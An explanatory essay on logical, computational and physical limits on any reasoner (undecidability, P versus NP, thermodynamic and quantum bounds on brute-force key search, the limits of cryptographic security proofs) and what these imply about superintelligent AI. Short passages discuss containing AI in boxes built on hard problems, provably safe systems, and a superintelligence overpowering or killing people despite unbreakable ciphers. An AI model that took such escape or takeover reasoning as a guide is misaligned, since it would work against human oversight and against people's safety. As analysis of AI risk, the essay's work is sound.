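# Computational hardness and physical limits on what a superior intelligence can achieve

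## What does it mean to say that a limit binds every intelligence?

A hard limit is a bound on achievement that does not change when the agent becomes more intelligent. For example, no program can determine, for every other program, whether that program will ever finish running, and no signal can travel faster than light. Mathematicians and physicists found many of these bounds in the twentieth century, for reasons that had little to do with artificial intelligence. The bounds became relevant to it when people began to ask what would happen if machines came to reason far better than humans do, because a limit on every reasoner would also limit those machines.

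The simplest form of the argument is that if no reasoner can do X, and a weaker party is safe as long as no one does X, then the weaker party is safe from a stronger one, however large the gap between them.

Tic-tac-toe is a simple example of a limit that binds every intelligence. The board has nine squares, so the players can fill it in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders, and a computer can go through all of them. Perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so no opponent, however intelligent, can beat a child who has memorised the right replies. *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer on predicting the behaviour of smarter agents, uses the game as its example of a domain with a ceiling on skill. Greater ability may also make little difference when a task is very hard. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes both tasks so easy that humans already do them almost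 perfectly and tasks so hard that even a superintelligence, a system far beyond any human in reasoning, would do them badly.

The mathematics of the board guarantees the child's safety only if she can play perfectly and her opponent can do nothing but make legal moves. An opponent who can rub out a mark or frighten her has other ways to win.

Encryption needs the same things. In an archived Reddit discussion, lazygraduatestudent, a commenter who studies complexity theory, imagined two people who throw out their computers and build two devices, connected by a wire, that hold only a text editor and RSA, a widely used encryption scheme. An eavesdropper would then have to break RSA or get hold of one of the devices. A limit that also stops the defender gives no protection, so cryptographers cannot use just any hard problem. The commenter pointed out that they need one that is hard for the adversary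 but easy for whoever holds the secret key, and that such problems are difficult to construct.

People can agree that no intelligence could perform a certain task and still disagree about whether that limit keeps anyone safe. A commenter on the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* grants that even a superintelligence may be unable to break some ciphers, but asks how that protects the owner of a bitcoin wallet if the machine can take the owner and the computer apart atom by atom.

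### Limits from logic, physics and missing information

How far we can rely on a claim of impossibility depends on its source, and the most reliable claims come from logic. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then build a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, whatever H outputs about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

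Turing proved that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Logicians call such a question undecidable. Because the result is a theorem, no later discovery will undo it. Some individual cases are still easy to decide. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print the number 7 will halt. Rice's theorem extends the impossibility to nearly all general questions about what programs do. *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, by reggieraye, lists it among the bounds on every reasoner.

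Physical limits rest on laws that physicists have tested very thoroughly by measurement, but these laws are not theorems, and a better theory could revise them. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and no part of a computer can influence another part faster than that. Energy and time also set bounds. Physical limits are easy to confuse with the limits of present engineering. Today's chips use far more energy per operation than any known law requires, and a cleverer engineer could close much of that gap.

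A reasoner may also lack the facts. If two different pasts would have left exactly the same traces, no amount of thought can tell them apart, so no reasoner can recover the result of a coin toss that left no trace. This follows from logic, but whether the traces really are the same is a separate question in each case, and a better investigator may find a trace that everyone else overlooked.

Forecasting faces a related problem. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as a disk. Five to the 12th power is about 244 million, and that many atoms side by side span roughly two centimetres. The growth of the error follows from the equations of motion. The claim that nobody can launch a ball with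 better than atomic precision is about physics, and the further claim that wars or markets behave like pinball would need its own evidence.

### Limits from the cost of computing

Many problems can be solved by a correct method that would take longer than the age of the universe to run. A problem is computationally hard if every method of solving it needs an infeasible amount of computation. Hardness depends on how fast that amount grows with the size of the problem, n.

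| Size n | n² steps | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Computer scientists call growth like n² or n³ polynomial, and treat it as efficient. Growth like 2ⁿ is exponential. At a billion steps a second, 2⁵⁰ steps take 13 days and 2¹⁰⁰ steps take about 40 trillion years. Better hardware barely helps with exponential growth. In the same time, a machine a million times faster can handle problems a thousand times larger with an n² method, but with a 2ⁿ method it can increase n by only about 20.

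P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with a sudoku, which may take an hour to fill in and seconds to check. Everything in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether everything in NP is also in P. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and an efficient method for any one of them would yield an efficient method for all of them. A standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of finding a setting of n yes-or-no variables that meets every condition in a list, where each condition links three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ settings to try.

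In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson described P ≠ NP as the standard opinion and added that nobody had any idea where to begin proving it. Researchers have proved the narrower result that a method which only tries one candidate after another, ignoring the structure of the problem, needs exponentially many steps. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani showed in 1994 that a quantum computer restricted in the same way still needs about 2^(n/2) steps. Nobody has ruled out a clever method that exploits the structure. "Most of these limits have not been proven," *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) says of the bounds in this part of computer science, although there is strong evidence for them.

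A limit on computer programs would not bind every intelligence if some natural process could get around it. According to folklore, soap film can. When two glass plates with pegs between them are dipped into soapy water, the film is supposed to settle into the shortest network joining the pegs, which is an NP-hard problem (at least as hard as anything in NP). Aaronson tried it. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network. With more pegs it failed more often, and dipping the same arrangement twice could produce two different networks. He went on to suggest that physicists might one day treat the hardness of NP-complete problems as a law of nature, like the ban on signals faster than light. *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems* (2026) applies this idea by counting it against a candidate theory of physics if the theory would allow these problems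 to be solved efficiently.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not make encrypted messages safe, because it would establish only worst-case hardness, meaning that any efficient method fails on at least some inputs. Known methods for 3-SAT solve many instances quickly and get stuck on others. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is also NP-hard, but Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* notes that people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. Cryptographers need average-case hardness, where almost every randomly chosen input is hard, because a cipher that is hard to break only in rare cases is useless.

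They also need a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. The usual candidate is multiplication of primes. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a moment, but someone who starts from 8,633 and tries dividing it by each prime in order finds a factor only on the twenty-fourth attempt. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplication is still easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes in a feasible time. A large enough quantum computer could do so using Peter Shor's method from the 1990s, so this function is at best one-way for ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. Such a proof would also establish P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP could be true even if one-way functions don't exist.

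A cipher's secret key is a string of bits. Three bits allow 8 keys, each further bit doubles the number, and 128 bits allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A brute-force attack tries every key, so the key length determines the size of the search no matter who carries it out. But the scheme may contain a flaw that lets an attacker skip most of that search. The belief that a problem has no such shortcut is called a hardness assumption, and practical cryptography depends on assumptions of this kind.

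### Movement in the conjectures

Since the autumn of 2026, these conjectures have been harder to treat as settled for practical purposes. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the 25-year-old conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reported that Anthropic had also claimed a refutation. P versus NP would remain open, because OpenAI's method is faster than exponential but not polynomial. OpenAI checked its proof with Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that week that nobody independent had yet validated the proof, and that the three specialists leading the outside review had warned against treating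 their involvement as certification.

If the proof holds, an assumption behind hundreds of papers would be false, but the new method would not make any actual 3-SAT problem easier to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the better of the method's two versions just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

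The gap between theory and practice also matters for P versus NP. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay from Pebblebed, warns that a proof of P = NP would break all existing practical cryptography. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that almost all of it would become breakable in theory, but not necessarily in practice. Mouha's claim is safer because a polynomial-time method can still be too slow to use. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would need 2⁷⁰⁰ steps for a 128-bit key, compared with 2¹²⁸ for brute force.

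Another claim from the same season supports hardness. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes a proof, credited to an internal Anthropic model, that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix in polynomially many steps. This is the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. If the proof is correct, it establishes a previously conjectured limit, though only for calculations of that algebraic form. The proof passed Lean's automated check, but according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician had checked it.

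Individual ciphers can weaken while the major hardness conjectures remain open. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported on 2 December that the US National Security Agency wanted an immediate move to newer encryption, following private warnings from AI companies. Three days later, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that AI laboratories had confirmed key encryption flaws and were working with the US government on them. *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal summary saying that government agencies nevertheless saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. A hardness assumption about a particular scheme is the most vulnerable kind of limit, since a single good idea can disprove it.

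### What people conclude from the limits

Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that hard limits can protect humanity. No system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, so they propose running powerful AI only with machine-checked proofs of safety. Finding such a proof may take superhuman intelligence, but cheap, simple hardware can check it.

Gwern accepts that the limits exist but thinks they leave ample room for machines to exceed human ability. On this view, a machine could do far better than people at the problems that matter without solving the hardest problems exactly.

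Others conclude that a superintelligence would be much less powerful than people fear. Pebblebed's essay presents hard problems as a way to build boxes "that no intelligence can escape", and The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that in complex contests even the cleverest player can have no winning move if it is outnumbered or badly positioned. The Reddit commenter makes the milder claim that a superintelligence would still beat humans at hard tasks, and could perhaps kill everyone, but would be far from omnipotent.

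## How much computation do the laws of physics allow?

Each guess in a brute-force attack takes some energy and some time. If the laws of physics set a minimum for either, a long enough key is safe from brute force by anyone, because intelligence cannot create energy. People often make this argument about 256-bit keys. Its strength depends on which minimum they assume, and the possible minimums lead to very different limits on computation.

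The two examples below are searches through all 128-bit keys and through all 256-bit keys. On average, an attacker finds the right key halfway through, which would halve the figures.

### The heat from erasing a bit

Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), traced the unavoidable heat from computing to operations that discard information. Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that John von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s, incorrectly, that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat.

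Landauer's main example is an instruction that sets a memory cell to 1 whatever it held before. The cell could have been in either of two states before the reset, but can be in only one afterwards. The laws of mechanics are reversible, so two different pasts cannot lead to exactly the same present. Some trace of the cell's old value must therefore survive elsewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat. Halving the number of possible states lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the surroundings must receive at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin.

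At room temperature, Landauer's principle sets a minimum of about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012, but *Landauer's Principle* (2016), an online note last updated in 2025, still calls it "somewhat disputed".

Suppose the attacker's machine erases one bit for each key it tries, which is a generous assumption because testing a key takes thousands of operations. There are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, so the whole search would take about 10¹⁸ joules. The world uses roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, so this is about as much energy as the world uses in 14 hours.

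A 256-bit search takes about 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun will radiate about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over a lifetime of ten billion years, so the attacker would need the lifetime output of nearly three trillion Suns. Landauer's bound falls with temperature, but a machine as cold as deep space, at 2.7 kelvin, would still need the lifetime output of 25 billion Suns.

### What real machines use

A 128-bit search is out of reach today because current hardware uses far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. The bound alone would not rule it out. Bitcoin mining gives a good measure of this energy use, since miners also search by brute force, computing hashes (short fingerprints of a block of data) until one has the required form.

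The best mining chips use 9 to 12 joules per trillion hashes, or about 10⁻¹¹ joules per hash, according to COINTURK's *Bitcoin ağ gücü 1 ZH seviyesine çıkarak yeniden yükselişe geçti* (2026). This is more than three billion times the energy needed to erase one bit at Landauer's bound. Some of the gap is unavoidable for ordinary chips, because each hash takes many thousands of operations on bits. If testing a key took as much energy as computing a hash, trying every 128-bit key would take over five million years' worth of the world's energy use.

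Exame's *Dificuldade de minerar bitcoin atinge o maior nível em 7 meses* (2026) reported in October that the whole network averaged just over 10²¹ hashes per second, which is about 3.2 × 10²⁸ a year, or roughly 2⁹⁵. At that many tries a year, a 128-bit search would take about 11 billion years. Swings in the rate hardly change the exponent. The network peaked at 1.28 × 10²¹ hashes per second in September 2025, and CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Records Second-Largest Difficulty Drop of 2026* (2026) reports that it mostly moved between 0.9 and 1.2 × 10²¹ in the following months.

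Even if every miner used the best chips, the network would draw around 10 gigawatts. A machine running at Landauer's bound on the same power, and erasing one bit per key, would finish the 128-bit search in about three years. The difference between three years and 11 billion years comes from engineering, so better engineering could reduce it.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer thought useful computers could not avoid erasing information. A machine could save everything it would otherwise discard, but its memory would fill with intermediate results, and clearing them would release the same heat later.

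Bennett's *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973) showed how to avoid this. His machine runs the computation while recording each step, copies the answer onto blank memory, and then runs the computation backwards to undo the record one step at a time. At the end, only the input and the answer remain, and the machine has erased nothing. This takes about twice as many steps and a large amount of temporary memory, though Bennett also showed how to reduce the memory by breaking a long computation into segments.

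This method suits a key search well. The machine tests a key, copies it to the output if it is correct, runs the test backwards and moves on to the next key. None of these steps requires erasing a bit, so the figure of 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules is a minimum only for machines that erase a bit per key. The heat per erased bit has a hard lower limit, but a cleverer designer can reduce the number of bits erased.

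Landauer came to agree, writing in *Information is Physical* (1991) that no step of a computation has to dissipate energy. In *Zig Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), he remarked that the first answers about the physical limits of information handling had all been misleading.

A machine that erases nothing may still give off heat because it has to finish in a reasonable time. *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (Bennett, 1982) describes models by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli that compute at a finite speed with no heat and no errors. However, Perlner and Liu (2017), in *Thermodynamic Analysis of Classical and Quantum Search Algorithms*, note the objection that small errors would build up in such models over a long computation. They prefer a model in which thermal noise jostles the machine back and forth along its path of steps, and a small push at each step keeps it moving forwards on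 average. A faster machine needs a harder push. By their rough estimate, running G steps in a row over a time t requires at least hG²/4t of energy, where h is Planck's constant.

Under this formula, sharing the work among more machines or allowing more time reduces the heat. If 10²¹ machines shared a 128-bit search for a year and each key took a single step, they would give off at least 6 × 10¹⁴ joules, less than a thousandth of the erasing machine's total. Reducing the heat of a 256-bit search is much harder. Even with one machine for every atom in the Earth, the search would have to last more than a million years for the reversible method to use less energy than erasure.

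Progress in building such machines has been slow. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* describes reversible superconducting circuits that ran at 4 kelvin and gave off less heat than Landauer's bound, but apparently could not scale. Ordinary chips would gain little from reversible logic, since they lose 30–60% of their energy in wires and the repeaters that boost signals along them. *Introduction to Reversible Computing*, written about 32 years after Bennett's proof, reported great advances in design but listed fast, cheap switches that lose much less energy than transistors among the unsolved problems.

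### How fast can matter compute?

Other bounds limit speed instead of heat. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann argued that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. For one kilogram, this is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Bremermann relied on an interpretation of the energy–time uncertainty principle that other physicists rejected. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) says the validity of his treatment "has been largely disputed".

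A firmer result gives a similar number. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), Margolus and Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least h/4E to change into a state that a measurement could reliably distinguish from its starting state.

The proof is short. Write the starting state as a mixture of energy levels Eₙ with weights pₙ that add up to 1. As time passes, each component rotates at a rate proportional to its energy, so the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

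S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−2πiEₙt/h).

The two states are perfectly distinguishable when S(t) = 0. Margolus and Levitin applied the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x ≥ 0, to each term of the real part of S(t). When S(t) = 0, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so the sine terms cancel and the inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, which gives t ≥ h/4E.

A system can switch back and forth between two states at this rate, but it can pass through a long sequence of distinct states only half as fast. One extra joule therefore allows at most about 3 × 10³³ more operations per second in a long computation.

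Lloyd applied the faster rate to a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop" and assumed that all of its mass-energy went into computing. It could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Splitting the energy among many processors does not change the total, because each one runs proportionally slower. Lloyd also estimated a speed of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and computes through the natural forces between nuclei and electrons.

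Now give the attacker a computer with the mass of the Earth, 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and count one operation per key.

| Machine | Keys per second | Time for all 256-bit keys |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin network, October 2026 | 10²¹ | 4 × 10⁴⁸ years |
| Earth-mass computer, Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter | 6 × 10⁶⁴ | about 60,000 years |
| Earth-mass computer, Bremermann's limit | 8 × 10⁷⁴ | under 2½ minutes |
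| Earth-mass computer, Lloyd's ultimate rate | 3 × 10⁷⁵ | 36 seconds |

Under Landauer's bound, a 256-bit key search needs nearly three trillion Suns, while under Bremermann's limit one planet could finish it in less than two and a half minutes. These results are consistent because they describe different machines. The Earth's entire mass-energy is about 5 × 10⁴¹ joules, far too little to erase one bit per key, so the fast machine has to be almost perfectly reversible. Anyone who claims that physics alone rules out the search is assuming that the attacker cannot build such a machine, which is a very safe assumption today but one about engineering.

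Lloyd's calculations show how hard the engineering would be. If the ultimate laptop used all its available memory, it would resemble a plasma at about 600 million kelvin. Correcting errors would produce heat, because it requires discarding information. To avoid overheating, the laptop could make no more than one error in ten billion operations. Even then, a box the size of a large book would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's entire output.

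Later work has argued for both higher and lower limits. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the laptop's maximum speed by a factor of a thousand for parallel work and a billion for serial work. Key search is parallel, so if the same thousandfold reduction applied to every kilogram of the Earth-mass computer, the search would take about ten hours instead of 36 seconds.

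*Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) questioned whether energy limits computing speed. Margolus and Levitin's theorem sets a minimum time for a system to reach a state fully distinguishable from its starting one, and many later authors treated that as the time for one operation. Jordan constructed theoretical systems whose computing speed grows without limit relative to their energy as the computation gets longer. He concluded that a speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel.

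*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that quantum computers already run exactly at the energy bound if one counts only the energy of the interactions that drive their logic gates. The energy in the mass of the atoms makes up nearly all of Lloyd's total but contributes nothing to their speed.

### Grover's quantum search

So far the attacker has had to try the keys one at a time. In 1996, Lov Grover found that a quantum computer can search N keys with about √N tests.

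A quantum computer can hold all N keys at once, each with an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of seeing that key when someone measures the machine. Running the key test on this combination tests every key together, but a measurement would still produce a random key. Grover's method makes the correct key more likely before the measurement. Each round runs the test to flip the sign of the correct key's amplitude, then replaces every amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes.

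With four keys, every amplitude starts at ½. Flipping the correct key's amplitude to −½ lowers the average to ¼. The replacement step then changes each wrong key's amplitude to 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0 and the correct key's to 2 × ¼ + ½ = 1, so a measurement gives the correct key with certainty after a single test. With N keys, each early round raises the correct key's amplitude by about 2/√N, and the amplitude gets close to 1 after about 0.79 × √N rounds. Searching for a 128-bit key takes about 2⁶⁴ tests instead of 2¹²⁸, and searching for a 256-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸.

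No quantum method that can only test keys can do substantially better. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved this in the 1994 result mentioned earlier, two years before Grover published his method. To see why, suppose a search algorithm runs with a test that rejects every key. At each test, the squared amplitudes of all the keys add up to 1. Over T tests they add up to T, so at least one of the N keys receives a total of no more than T/N.

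When that key is made the correct one, the outcome can change only through the amplitude the algorithm gave it. If the squares of the T amplitudes add up to at most T/N, the amplitudes themselves add up to at most T/√N, and the algorithm's final state can shift by at most twice that amount. The algorithm can detect the key only if the shift is of order 1, so T must be at least of order √N.

This is a hard limit for any computer that obeys quantum mechanics, because the proof covers every possible algorithm that doesn't exploit the internal structure of a cipher, including those nobody has thought of. Algorithms that do exploit internal structure, such as Shor's method for factoring, can achieve far more than a square-root speedup.

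Grover's method also gains less from extra machines than ordinary search does. If a million ordinary computers divide the keys among themselves, they finish a million times faster than one would. Quantum computers dividing the keys the same way would each still need √(N/1,000,000) rounds, so a million of them finish only a thousand times faster than one and do a thousand times more work in total. The rounds have to run one after another because each uses the amplitudes that the previous one produced.

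A quantum computer that could test a billion keys per second, far faster than any that exists, would need about 460 years to find a 128-bit key. Finishing in a year would take about 210,000 such machines, and finishing in a day about 28 billion.

Perlner and Liu found that Grover's method may have no advantage in energy use. They considered an ordinary computer that thermal noise alone carries through the search, so that it uses energy only to prepare its memory and read out the answer. For large searches, its energy use grows as N/t for a search that takes time t, as it does for Grover's method. This result relies on a heuristic assumption about how such machines behave at different temperatures, and without it the ordinary computer needs much more memory. They concluded that ordinary brute force could compete with Grover's method if memory became very cheap.

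Cryptographers usually guard against Grover's algorithm by doubling the key length, which restores the original number of tests. *Revisiting thermodynamics in computation and information theory* (2021) concludes from this kind of analysis that doubling is unnecessary. That conclusion depends on estimates of future hardware costs, but breaking a 256-bit key would take about 2¹²⁸ quantum tests regardless of those costs.

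### Signal delay and memory

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* argues that the energy bounds are too loose to constrain practical computers, but that a limit from signal delay is reasonably tight. At 5 gigahertz, light travels 6 centimetres in one clock cycle, and signals in wires are slower. A larger computer has more processors, but signals take longer to travel between them.

In 1988, David Fisher worked out how the finite speed of signals limits parallel computing. In time t, a signal can reach only processors within a distance proportional to t. In three dimensions, the number of these processors grows as t³. Each can take a number of steps proportional to t, so the total work grows as t⁴. A job that takes a single processor 10¹² steps therefore needs at least about 1,000 steps on any three-dimensional parallel machine, and about 10,000 on a flat one, ignoring constant factors.

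The fourth root of 2²⁵⁶ is 2⁶⁴, so the 256-bit search takes 2⁶⁴ steps. If the processors are 30 centimetres across and take a billion steps per second, the search lasts about 585 years and the computer is a ball 585 light-years in radius, which would collapse under its own gravity long before it was complete. Smaller and faster processors reduce these numbers, which is how the Earth-mass computer can finish in minutes. Signal delay inside that computer matters little, because each processor can search its own share of the keys without waiting for the others.

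Physics also limits memory. Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter occupying one litre can store about 2 × 10³¹ bits if all of it turns into radiation, or about 10²⁵ bits if each nucleus stores one bit. Moving data in and out also takes time. At 10¹² bits per second, reading 10²³ bits one after another would take thousands of years.

This limit has little effect on brute force, since the attacker has to remember only which key comes next, but it does affect attackers who try to save time by preparing a table of answers in advance. At one bit per nucleus, a table with a single bit for each 128-bit key would weigh about 34 billion tonnes. For 256-bit keys, the table would have the mass of 6 × 10²¹ Suns.

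## Why is good encryption thought to resist any intelligence?

A long key defeats brute force, but an attacker who finds a flaw in a cipher doesn't need brute force. Mathematicians have proved that one kind of cipher, the one-time pad, has no such flaw. The evidence for everyday ciphers is weaker, either a proof that any flaw would also give a way to solve a famous hard problem or only a long record of failed attacks.

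### The one-time pad

Two people share a secret key, which is a list of random letters, one for each letter they intend to send. To encrypt, the sender counts A as 0, B as 1 and so on, and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, starting again at A after passing Z. With the key QBXM, the message HOLD becomes XPIP. The receiver subtracts the key to recover HOLD.

An eavesdropper who intercepts XPIP can try all 456,976 four-letter keys. The key QBXM gives HOLD, FLXE gives SELL, and every other four-letter string also comes up exactly once. All the keys were equally likely, so trying them gives her no evidence about which message was sent. If she thought beforehand that the message was 70% likely to be SELL, she should still think so. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the proof of this in 1949. It holds however intelligent the eavesdropper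 is, because she can't work out by reasoning which key was used.

With a one-time pad, encrypting a one-gigabyte file takes a gigabyte of random key, which the two people must exchange safely in advance and never use again. If they encrypt two messages with the same key, codebreakers can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which removes the key and leaves a mixture of the two messages that they can often separate. American codebreakers read part of the Soviet Union's wartime messages because the Soviets had issued some pages of key twice.

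Shannon also proved that no cipher can achieve the same secrecy with fewer keys than possible messages. If there are fewer keys, trying every key on a ciphertext produces a list with some messages missing, and the eavesdropper can rule those out. With a 128-bit key and a few dozen letters of English, usually only one key gives readable text. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could therefore find any short key, and people who use one depend on the search taking too long.

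The pad hides a message but doesn't protect it from changes. An attacker who guesses that XPIP means HOLD can replace it with IFIX, which decrypts to SELL. Information-theoretic authentication prevents this, again with no hardness assumption. The sender and recipient share secret numbers a and b, both smaller than a large prime p. The sender turns the message into a number m, also smaller than p, and attaches a tag, which is the remainder when a × m + b is divided by p. After a forger sees one message and its tag, p pairs of a and b remain possible, and each pair gives a different tag for any other message. Her chance of forging a tag is therefore 1 in p, or about 1 in 10³⁸ for a 128-bit prime. Each further message needs a new b.

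### What a security proof proves

For schemes with short keys, cryptographers use reductions. A reduction is a method for turning any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to a problem that people believe is hard.

One example is Michael Rabin's 1979 public-key encryption scheme, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the owner of a private key can decrypt. The published key is the product of two secret primes, such as 8,633 = 89 × 97. To encrypt, the sender squares the message and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8,633. Decrypting means finding a square root, which is easy for someone who knows the primes.

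If someone built a box that found these square roots without the primes, we could use it to factor 8,633. We pick a number at random, say 10, and give the box its square, 100. Four numbers below 8,633 have squares that leave a remainder of 100 when divided by 8,633: 10, 4,084, 4,549 and 8,623. The box receives only 100, so its answer can't depend on which of the four we picked. Half the time, it will output neither our number nor 8,633 minus our number, which in this case means 4,084 or 4,549. If it outputs 4,549, we subtract 10 to get 4,539, which is 51 × 89. Euclid's method for finding common factors, applied to 4,539 and 8,633, then quickly gives 89. The chance that ten attempts all fail is less than one in a thousand.

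This argument holds however the box works, even if it contains a superintelligence or an algorithm nobody has thought of. If no reasoner can factor large numbers in a feasible time, none can break Rabin's scheme by finding square roots. Cryptographers can make this claim about every possible attacker, including those they know nothing about, but only by assuming that factoring is hard.

The proof also covers only the attacks in its definition of security. An attacker who can persuade the owner to decrypt numbers the attacker chooses can use the answers to learn the primes. Cryptographers responded by writing stricter definitions that let the attacker request decryptions, and by designing schemes that meet them.

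The amount of computation the reduction needs also matters. If it has to run the attack about 2²⁰ (a million) times, then a problem that takes 2¹²⁸ steps to solve guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least about 2¹⁰⁸ steps. However, Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a standard built on it. A better algorithm for the hard problem may help only with sizes that nobody uses.

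### Impagliazzo's five worlds

All of this cryptography, apart from schemes like the one-time pad, needs P ≠ NP. If P = NP, there are no one-way functions, because anyone could recover an input from its output one bit at a time. The first question would be whether any input beginning with 1 gives this output. This question is in NP because a computer could quickly check such an input, so if P = NP, it could also answer the question quickly. The next question would fix the second bit, and 256 questions would recover a 256-bit input.

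Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP is enough to guarantee that good encryption exists. In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all consistent with what mathematicians had proved by then.

| World | What is true there | Which cryptography works |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, with fast methods | Only schemes that need no hardness, such as the one-time pad |
| Heuristica | NP has hard instances, but typical ones are easy | The same |
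| Pessiland | Typical instances can be hard, but there are no one-way functions | The same |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | Also ciphers with a shared key, message authentication and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Also secret communication between strangers |

In Heuristica, finding a hard instance takes about as long as solving it. In Pessiland, people can easily produce hard instances, but not together with their solutions. Pessiland's hard instances are therefore useless for cryptography, because the owner of a key must know the solution to a problem that no one else can solve. P ≠ NP holds in every world except Algorithmica.

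Much of cryptography still works in Minicrypt, because theorists have shown how to turn any one-way function into a cipher or a digital signature, which lets anyone check who wrote a message. But people there can't agree on a secret over a tapped line, at least not with a large advantage over the eavesdropper.

In 1974 Ralph Merkle invented a method that gives two people a small advantage over an eavesdropper. One person publishes a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a numbered key. The other picks a puzzle at random, solves it and announces the key's number. The two now share a key after about a million steps each, while the eavesdropper has to solve half a million puzzles on average, which takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps. An adversary with far more computing power could easily make up that difference.

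### Messy ciphers and structured problems

The difference between Minicrypt and Cryptomania also appears in the design of real schemes. In a symmetric cipher, both sides use the same key, so the designer can scramble the message in any way that can be reversed with the key. AES, the standard symmetric cipher since 2001, encrypts 128 bits at a time and runs 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, moves and mixes the bytes, and adds bits derived from the key. After two rounds, every byte depends on every byte of the input.

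No reduction connects AES to a well-known hard problem. People trust it because a quarter of a century of attacks has failed.

A public-key scheme needs mathematical structure because it must have a trapdoor, a secret that makes a hard calculation easy. RSA, like Rabin's scheme, publishes a product of two primes. If that number is 8,633 and the published exponent is 5, the sender encrypts the message 10 by dividing 10⁵ = 100,000 by 8,633 and keeping the remainder, 5,037. The owner recovers 10 by raising 5,037 to the power 5,069 and again taking the remainder after dividing by 8,633. She worked out 5,069 from the primes, and anyone who factors 8,633 can do the same. Nobody has proved that breaking RSA requires factoring, so there may be another way.

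Other public-key schemes use different structures:

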